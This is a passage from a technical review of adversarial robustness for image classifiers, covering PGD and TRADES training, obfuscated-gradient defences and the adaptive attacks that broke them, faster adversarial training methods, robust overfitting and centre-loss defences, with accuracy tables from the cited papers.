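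Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack both networks. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the previously reported robust accuracy as 47.04%, so AutoAttack lowered it by three percentage points. Of the 49 non-random models Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than ten points. The conjecture that gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD has held up fairly well for this network, although Croce and Hein also found that PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss can make it fail badly on others.

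The MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%. The small drop is less reassuring because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack in the set left it at 90.57%. The threshold in the first layer may explain this, since pixels well below it have a gradient of exactly zero.

### Obfuscated gradients

Many other defences appeared at the same time as PGD training, and several reported comparable or higher robust accuracy, also under iterative attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness. The paper left out the other three, of which two came with mathematical proofs and one claimed robustness only to black-box attacks.

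Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made gradients useless to the attacker. In earlier cases of gradient masking, such as one-step adversarial training, the network had learned to do this during training. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within each paper's chosen threat model. The table shows some of the results for a budget of 0.031.

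| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original paper's attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the defence has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding stays constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when working backwards to the gradient. They called this method "backward pass differentiable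 approximation". For defences that clean up a picture and return something close to the original, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can simply compute the gradient as if the clean-up did nothing.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time. One such defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. A gradient computed for one draw may not help against the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units inside the network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, but an attack that averaged over ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

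Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use generative models, which have learned what typical pictures look like, to clean up a suspicious picture by making it more typical. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control when it is calculated backwards through every round of this process. Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN by searching among the pictures its generative model can produce, which a perfect clean-up would leave unchanged. They found adversarial examples for every picture, but the actual clean-up was imperfect and its errors happened to undo these examples. Another attack, their one partial success, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

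Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a test has run into masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

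In each case, an attacker with more power or better information does no better, or does worse, so the attack must be flawed. These signs sometimes appeared in a defence's own evaluation. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another network. The list is not complete, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients.

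### Why adversarial training survived

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was cascade adversarial training, whose developers had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The other, PGD training, keeps more than 70% accuracy at that budget. Athalye and colleagues list PGD training at 47% at a budget of 0.031, and they could not invalidate the original claims about it.

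PGD training adds nothing to the network that would block a gradient. The attacks found adversarial examples for more than half of the test pictures, which suggests that the gradients were still useful to an attacker. Mądry and colleagues had also run the tests that correspond to the five warning signs. One-step training had let a network weaken the training attack by bending the loss surface right around the clean picture. Bending it only there is not enough to weaken PGD, which starts at a random point and computes a new gradient after every step.

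Adding PixelDefend to PGD training did not improve robustness, and adding thermometer encoding reduced it, to 30% accuracy under attack. The network with thermometer encoding was trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it did not become robust to strong attacks.

Withstanding known attacks is weaker evidence of a defence's robustness than a proof. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. They also noted that adversarial training had been difficult at ImageNet scale, and that training only on l-infinity changes gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

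Their paper raised the standard for new defences. They ask developers to state a precise claim under a clear threat model, and ideally to publish code and a trained model. Making an attack slower does not count as robustness. Most importantly, developers should test with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If they then change the defence, they need a new attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The thirteen defences examined in that paper still failed against better attacks.

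## The costs of adversarial training

PGD training withstood the attacks of 2018, but it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. With seven attack steps, each weight update also takes about eight times as much computing as in ordinary training. If training goes on too long, the network becomes less robust on new pictures even as it improves on the training pictures.

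### Why robustness may lower clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training on the full training sets gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. Although adversarial training shows the network more varied pictures, it raised clean accuracy only when training pictures were scarce, and mostly on MNIST. To explain the drop in accuracy, they built an artificial task in which it is unavoidable.

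The task has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the true class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. If the means are +0.03 and −0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

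An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that averages them is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error δ on this task has robust accuracy of at most 0.95/0.05 × δ = 19δ. Clean accuracy of 99% thus limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. An attacked input from class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. Clean inputs from class −1 have the same combination in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier has to give both inputs the same answer. Because this combination makes up 95% of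 attacked inputs but only 5% of clean ones, each percentage point of clean accuracy lost can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

### Non-robust features in real pictures

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same conflict in photographs. They call a feature useful if its product with the true class (+1 or −1) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change. In the artificial task, an attack lowers the average for the strong feature from 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05) to 0.84. It lowers the average for a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature is useful but not robust.

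In their main experiment, they trained a network on pictures that appear to have the wrong labels. For each training picture, they chose a target class, made a small change that caused an ordinary network to return that class, and labelled the changed picture with it. For example, a dog with a few invisible changes towards "cat" was labelled a cat. A new network trained only on these pictures reached good accuracy on unaltered test pictures. The training set contained no correct information about the classes that a person could see, so the small changes must have carried features that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

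In one version of the experiment, the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". A network could have learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat, and would then have failed on the test set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks evidently learn the non-robust features even when the robust ones indicate a different class.

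Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with mostly robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded its feature vector for each training picture. For each vector, they then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network produced nearly the same vector. A network trained on the resulting pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's feature vectors, the newly trained network again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

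These results suggest that PGD training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using features that help on clean pictures but fail under attack. They also suggest that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task are likely to learn similar non-robust features. But such features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct adversarial examples that do not use them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such examples "adversarial bugs".

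### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

If robustness costs clean accuracy, a developer may want to control the exchange. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7% and, under 20 steps of PGD, a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%.

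A count of errors has no useful slope, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each part with a loss that is never smaller than it. With two classes, let the network output a score f(x) that is positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, and let φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). This function is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative. If the network misclassifies a clean picture x with true class y, then f(x) × y is zero or negative, so φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. If an attacker can find a version x′ on the other side of the boundary, then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. The sum

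φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)

is therefore at least as large as the robust error. The second term does not contain the true class. It compares the network's two outputs with each other, whereas PGD training compares the output for the attacked picture with the label.

For more than two classes, the method, known as TRADES, uses

cross-entropy(p(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of KL(p(x), p(x′)),

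where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ. For the cat picture in the opening section, the clean loss is 0.49, and the divergence between the original and altered probabilities is about 0.07. If the altered picture is the worst one permitted, the TRADES loss is 0.56 with a weight (1/λ) of 1 and about 0.90 with a weight of 6. A larger weight puts more pressure on the network to give the same probabilities for both pictures, and less on getting the clean one right.

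The search for x′ uses PGD steps that raise the divergence. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the clean picture, and its gradient there is also zero. The table shows how the weight affects a small CIFAR-10 network attacked with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 0.031.

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
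| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, an easier task, the same increases hardly affected clean accuracy.

A wide network trained using TRADES with a weight of 6 had 84.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the two networks' robust accuracies on RobustBench are 53.08% and 44.04%, so TRADES still led by about nine points.

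Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defence with a penalty similar to that of TRADES, did much worse. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training on clean and attacked pictures with a penalty on the distance between their logits. Unlike TRADES, the method chooses the attacked picture to maximise the ordinary loss, not the penalty. Kannan et al. reported record robustness on ImageNet, but within months Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for many more steps and brought the accuracy close to zero. The penalty had mostly made the loss harder for the attack to maximise.

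TRADES can have a milder form of this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES training leads to gradient masking with certain batch sizes, weights and learning rates, according to *AUTO-ART*, a review of testing methods by Talluri (2026). The proposed remedies include checking whether the attack has converged and adding random noise to the training images. The TRADES network on RobustBench scored only 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so it shows little sign of masking, but a new network trained with other settings needs its own test.

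### Is the loss inevitable?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of clean accuracy may be inevitable, whatever the training method. They acknowledge that, for their artificial task, they assume no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. People seem to be both when classifying photographs, although the researchers note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from how robustness is defined. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line divided into stripes as wide as the perturbation budget, and the class alternates from stripe to stripe. A perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe.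 A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% error on both measures, so it counts as more robust. Yet a point moved into the next stripe belongs to the other class, and the perfect classifier labels it correctly. If robust error compared the classifier's answer with the true class of the changed input, the perfect classifier would have no error on either measure.

The same objection applies to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. In that task, an unperturbed input with a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1 almost always belongs to class −1. The objection is weaker for photographs, because a change of 8/255 hardly ever makes a dog look like a cat to a person. A classifier that labelled photographs as people do would therefore have no such conflict between accuracy and robustness.

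Another reply is that better training can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training. An ordinary, accurate network first labels extra pictures. A second network then trains robustly on the original and extra pictures, learning to match the first network's labels on the extra ones even under attack. Robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning, which a later section discusses.

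Neither reply has removed the loss of clean accuracy in practice. The best CIFAR-10 network from Pang, Lin and colleagues on RobustBench has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. Both figures are well above those of TRADES, partly because the network is larger and was trained with a million synthetic images. However, an ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss in clean accuracy for 186 robust networks from RobustBench by comparing each with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average differences. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

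| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Difference, same or similar design | Difference, same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

For 94 of the networks, Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary network of the same design and used the figure for a related design instead. This substitution matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten exact matches remain. The averages also cover networks published between 2018 and 2024, so they describe the field's history better than its current state.

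Recent robust networks lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust average 93.65%. On RobustBench, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and a robust network of the same design has 92.44%, a difference of only 2.3 points, although the robust one also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Some developers instead combine a robust network with an ordinary one, and one such combination has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. The gap is still large on harder datasets. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.94% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

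### Free and Fast adversarial training

Computing time has been easier to reduce. A K-step PGD attack needs K gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about K + 1 times as long as usual. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 7-step training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. For adversarial training on ImageNet, one earlier team had used 53 processors and another had used 128.

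Shafahi and colleagues based their method, Free adversarial training, on the observation that ordinary training already does most of the computation needed for an attack step. Once backpropagation has found the gradient for the weights, continuing to the pixels takes almost no extra computation.

1. Take a batch of pictures and add the changes left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
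3. Update the weights to lower the loss. Move each colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and bring any change that is now too large back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m updates, then go on to the next batch.

To keep the total number of updates the same, the developer divides the number of passes through the training set by m. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD from ten random starts.

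| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

Free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD training and at first seemed slightly more robust. But it was slightly less robust when tested with AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 41.47% for Free training and 44.04% for PGD training. Pang and colleagues later added hypersphere embedding to Free training and TRADES.

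Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) pointed out in *Fast is better than free* that Free training still needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10. Their alternative, Fast adversarial training, returned to FGSM but started the single step from a random point within the budget. Each weight update needs two gradient computations instead of eight. Tramèr and colleagues had tried one-step training with a random start on MNIST without success, but their random step used only part of the budget. RobustBench lists a small Fast-trained network at 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is less than a percentage point below that of the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

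### Catastrophic overfitting and SORA

One-step training can still collapse without warning, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. At first, accuracy under FGSM and PGD rises together. Then, within a few passes through the data and sometimes within one, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumps and may exceed clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues showed the same pattern.

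Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse partly to the fixed size of the attack step. If every training attack moves each colour value by 8/255, the network only has to lower the loss at that distance, and the loss can be high at smaller ones. When they tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes, it still classified many pictures correctly at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. PGD finds these errors because it checks intermediate points, which a full-size FGSM step skips.

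Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the start and the end of a step. Suppose that over a step of 0.02 (about 5/255) the slope falls to half its starting value. If it goes on falling at the same rate, it will reach zero at 0.04, where the loss is highest. In general, with v as the slope at the end divided by the slope at the start, the best step is

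0.02 / (1 − v),

up to a maximum of 16/255. If the slope has not fallen at all, SORA uses the maximum. It then draws a random step between zero and this value for each colour value, so that the network cannot adapt to one fixed size. Training computes both gradients anyway, and SORA keeps a running average of v from earlier batches, so the adjustment adds almost no time.

The table compares SORA with other one-step methods at a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise, and AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the clean originals. PathMNIST is a set of medical images, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

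| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

SORA's large advantage on PathMNIST depends on the adaptive step. Without it, accuracy under ten steps of PGD falls from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random variation lowers it by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step almost throughout training, so the step changed little there. Each rival method used one set of settings for all datasets. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

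### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described how networks overfit as PGD training continues. Robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising to the end, but on test pictures it peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then declines. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy on test pictures usually holds steady or improves even after the network has fitted the whole training set.

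The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them periodically during training, and keeps the weights that do best on them. Using the test images for this would make the final accuracy figure too high. RobustBench lists the network of Rice and colleagues at 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is over nine percentage points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network and about the same as that of TRADES. The network is twice as wide as either, so early stopping does not explain the whole gain. Still, the result raises doubts about how much of TRADES's lead came from its loss function.

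Wu and colleagues (2020) tackled the decline itself in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Their method attacks the weights as well as the pictures:

min over w of max over v of the average over pictures of [ max over x′ of L(w + v, x′, y) ].

Here w is the weights, and v is a small change to them, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. After attacking the pictures, the developer moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and returns to the original weights before applying the update. This favours weights around which the loss is flat, and networks with such weights tend to lose less robustness between training and test pictures. The method adds about one gradient computation to the eight that 7-step PGD training needs.

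On RobustBench, a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation has 85.36% clean and 56.17% robust accuracy. The TRADES network of the same design has 84.92% and 53.08%, so robustness improved without any loss of clean accuracy.

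## Defences that gather features around class centres, 2018 to 2020

A network classifies a picture by where the picture's feature vector z falls, and an attack succeeds when it moves z into the region of another class. This suggests that a network would be harder to attack if training grouped each class's features tightly and kept the groups far apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial examples exist mainly because the features of different classes lie too close together.

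A defence that gathers features around class centres would avoid both drawbacks of adversarial training. It changes only the loss, so training requires no attacks, and the network never has to fit altered images that might lower its clean accuracy. Several papers reported that this worked. Stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of some of these networks to almost zero, and the ones that kept a useful part of their robustness had also trained on attacked images.

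### Fixed centres, as far apart as possible

In ordinary training, the last layer's weights and the features are learned together, and nothing sets how far apart the classes end up. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) replaced that layer with fixed class centres, one point in feature space for each class, chosen before training. The network returns the class whose centre is nearest to the feature vector z.

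To decide where the centres should go, they analysed an idealised case. The features of each class form a round cloud about their centre, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The boundary between two classes is then the plane halfway between their centres. If the centres are a distance D apart, the average distance from a random point of either class to this plane is

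√(2/π) × e^(−D²/8) + (D/2) × (1 − 2Φ(−D/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once D exceeds 10, this is D/2 to within a millionth of its value. The classifier is only as robust as its closest pair of classes, so its robustness in feature space is about half the smallest distance between any two centres.

Moving all the centres outwards would raise this figure without limit, so the researchers gave every centre the same norm r (its distance from the origin). They proved that the smallest distance is then largest when all pairs are equally far apart. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With L classes, every pair is

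r × √(2L / (L − 1))

apart. They set r to 10 because it gave the lowest clean error in cross-validation. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the centres are therefore 10 × √(20/9), or about 14.9, apart.

A short algorithm constructs the centres for L classes. The first centre is (1, 0, 0, …). For each later centre, the algorithm sets one entry at a time so that the dot product with every earlier centre is −1/(L − 1), then uses the next entry to bring the length to 1. Finally, it multiplies every centre by r. With three classes and r = 10, the centres are (10, 0), (−5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7).

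On CIFAR-10, the new network's reported clean error was 8.0%, only slightly above the ordinary network's 7.1%. Under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, reported accuracy at a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) was 5.5% for the ordinary network and 91.2% for the new one. At a budget of 0.20 (51/255), the new network's reported accuracy was still 89.7%.

Accuracy that hardly falls when the budget grows fivefold is one of the warning signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues published in the same year. Another result in the defence paper also suggested masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the new network on nearly every picture, with an average distortion of only 2.80 levels per colour value. That was about four times the 0.67 it needed on the ordinary network, but far less than the iterative attack was allowed. The two attacks measure distortion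 differently, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is hard to explain unless the iterative attack was failing.

### Softmax and the centre loss

The 2018 networks still used softmax and cross-entropy in training, with logits computed from the distances to the class centres. Pang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that softmax itself spreads the features thinly. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the loss keeps falling as the feature vector z moves further from the other classes, even if z also moves away from its own centre.

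They replaced it with half the squared distance from z to the centre of the true class y:

½ × ‖z − μ_y‖².

This loss is called the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. The table compares it with the 2018 loss for a cat picture, using the three centres above, with the cat centre at (10, 0).

| Feature vector | Distance to the cat centre | 2018 softmax loss | Centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 2.8 | 3 × 10^−45 | 4 |
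| (10, 0) | 0 | 1 × 10^−65 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 10 | 1 × 10^−130 | 50 |

Of the three points, (20, 0) has the lowest softmax loss, although it lies far outside the group. All three losses are also so close to zero that training barely moves z. The centre loss is lowest at the centre, and its gradient grows with z's distance from it. Pang and colleagues concede that features do not actually go to infinity under softmax, since batch normalisation limits them and the distance grows only slowly as the loss falls.

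The case for dense groups rests on the finding that robust learning needs more training examples than ordinary learning. Adding pictures is difficult, but a developer can pack the features of the existing ones more closely, so that each has more neighbours of its own class. Density here means the number of training points in a small region of feature space divided by the region's volume. Under softmax, the relevant points share both a true class and a strongest rival class, which leaves an average of N/L² points for N pictures and L classes. The centre loss requires only a shared true class, which raises the average to N/L. For ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures and 1,000 classes, the average is 1.3 pictures under softmax and 1,300 under the centre loss.

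Face recognition had used a similar loss since 2016, with centres that moved during training. On its own, that loss lets all features and centres shrink to zero, where every distance is zero, so developers have to combine it with softmax. The new loss works on its own because its centres are fixed and cannot shrink.

The table gives results for a small network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD. Attacks on networks trained with the centre loss used that loss instead of cross-entropy.

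| Training | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 92.9% | 1% or less | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| fixed centres with softmax (2018) | 92.4% | 1% or less | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| centre loss, randomly placed centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| centre loss, evenly spaced centres | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| PGD training, softmax | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
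| PGD training, centre loss | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The second row shows that the same group's 2018 claims did not hold. A targeted attack at 8/255 reduced that method's accuracy to at most 1%. The centre loss appeared to protect about a quarter of the images without using attacks during training, and it barely reduced clean accuracy. Most of this gain remained when the centres were placed at random, so tight clusters seemed to matter more than even spacing.

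Combined with PGD training, the centre loss added only 1.1 points at the budget used in training. It helped more when the training attacks were targeted, raising accuracy under the untargeted attack from 47.8% to 53.5% at 8/255 and from 16.0% to 45.1% at 16/255. The 45.1% figure is suspicious because doubling the budget lowered the softmax network's accuracy by 31.8 points but the centre-loss network's by only 8.4.

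### Attacking the centres directly

In their 2020 study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues chose the centre loss to represent the many defences that replace cross-entropy. They first looked at the logits, which this network computes from the distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. These values fit the spacing of the centres, since a picture whose features lie on its own centre has a squared distance of 0 to that centre and about 222 to each of the others.

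Softmax turns a logit gap of 200 into a probability of e^−200, or about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero too, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow, as with defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant had broken distillation, but here it lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Division does not change the classifier's answers, so it should not have lowered the accuracy of a robust defence at all.

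The positions of the centres may explain why division did not help more. After division, the nine wrong classes have almost equal probabilities, so the gradient in feature space points towards the average of their centres. Since the ten centres add up to zero, that average lies on the opposite side of the origin from the true centre. A feature vector that starts at its own centre and moves in that direction has to travel 10 units, to the origin, before any other class ties with the true one. It would reach the boundary after 7.45 units if it moved straight towards one other centre.

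The successful attack took the direct route. Tramèr and colleagues picked a wrong class i and minimised

‖z − μ_i‖²

by gradient descent on the pixels, without any softmax. They repeated this for each of the other classes. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the first evaluation contained no adaptive attacks and relied on cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks at some length. Their untargeted version of PGD increased the distance between z and its true centre. This is a poor goal for an attacker, because z can move away from that centre without nearing any boundary, as it does between (10, 0) and (20, 0) in the example. In an appendix, they acknowledge that an attacker who wants a wrong answer does better with the difference between z's distance to the true centre and its distance to the nearest wrong centre.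 They used that version only in the attack of Carlini and Wagner.

Their targeted version of PGD reduced the distance to one wrong class centre. This is nearly the same as the attack that later succeeded, but it left accuracy at 26.6%. Trying every wrong class, and counting an image as safe only if every attempt fails, would lower this figure. Neither paper shows whether this explains the whole difference between the two results.

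Pang and colleagues had also tested the network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly. As they gave SPSA more samples, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They took this agreement as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks used the same untargeted objective, so the agreement shows only that the gradients of that objective were sound. An attack with a better objective might still have lowered accuracy further.

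### Hidden layers, clusters and triplets

The defence of Mustafa and colleagues learns its centres during training. It combines the usual cross-entropy with an extra loss that lowers the distance from z to its own centre, raises the average distance from z to the other centres, and raises the distances between the centres. The defence applies this loss at several depths of the network. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the extra loss on the last feature layer only, 20.7% with two layers and 27.2% with three. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7%, with 91.9% clean accuracy.

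These researchers checked for three warning signs of masked gradients and found none. Iterative attacks did better than one-step attacks, white-box attacks did better than transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. An attack on the full training loss, including the new terms, lowered the 46.7% accuracy only to 44.8%. But their PGD attack could not search the whole permitted range. It took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a colour value that started at one limit could get no further than its original value.

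Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, gave each class two centres. Their method, ClusTR, first trains an ordinary network to about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It then removes the last layer and trains further with a loss that pulls each feature vector towards the nearest centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. After each pass through the data, a clustering algorithm recomputes the centres. ClusTR alone reached 47.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Adding a one-step version of TRADES, which reached only 43.4% by itself, raised this to 74.0%.

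An attack on the clustering loss lowered robust accuracy from 74.0% to 66.5%, a drop that Alfarra and colleagues called marginal. They claimed robustness only to PGD and warned that other attacks might find weaknesses. The original 74.0% was itself a reason for doubt, because it is higher than the best figure now on RobustBench for this dataset and budget. That figure is 73.71%, from a far larger 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

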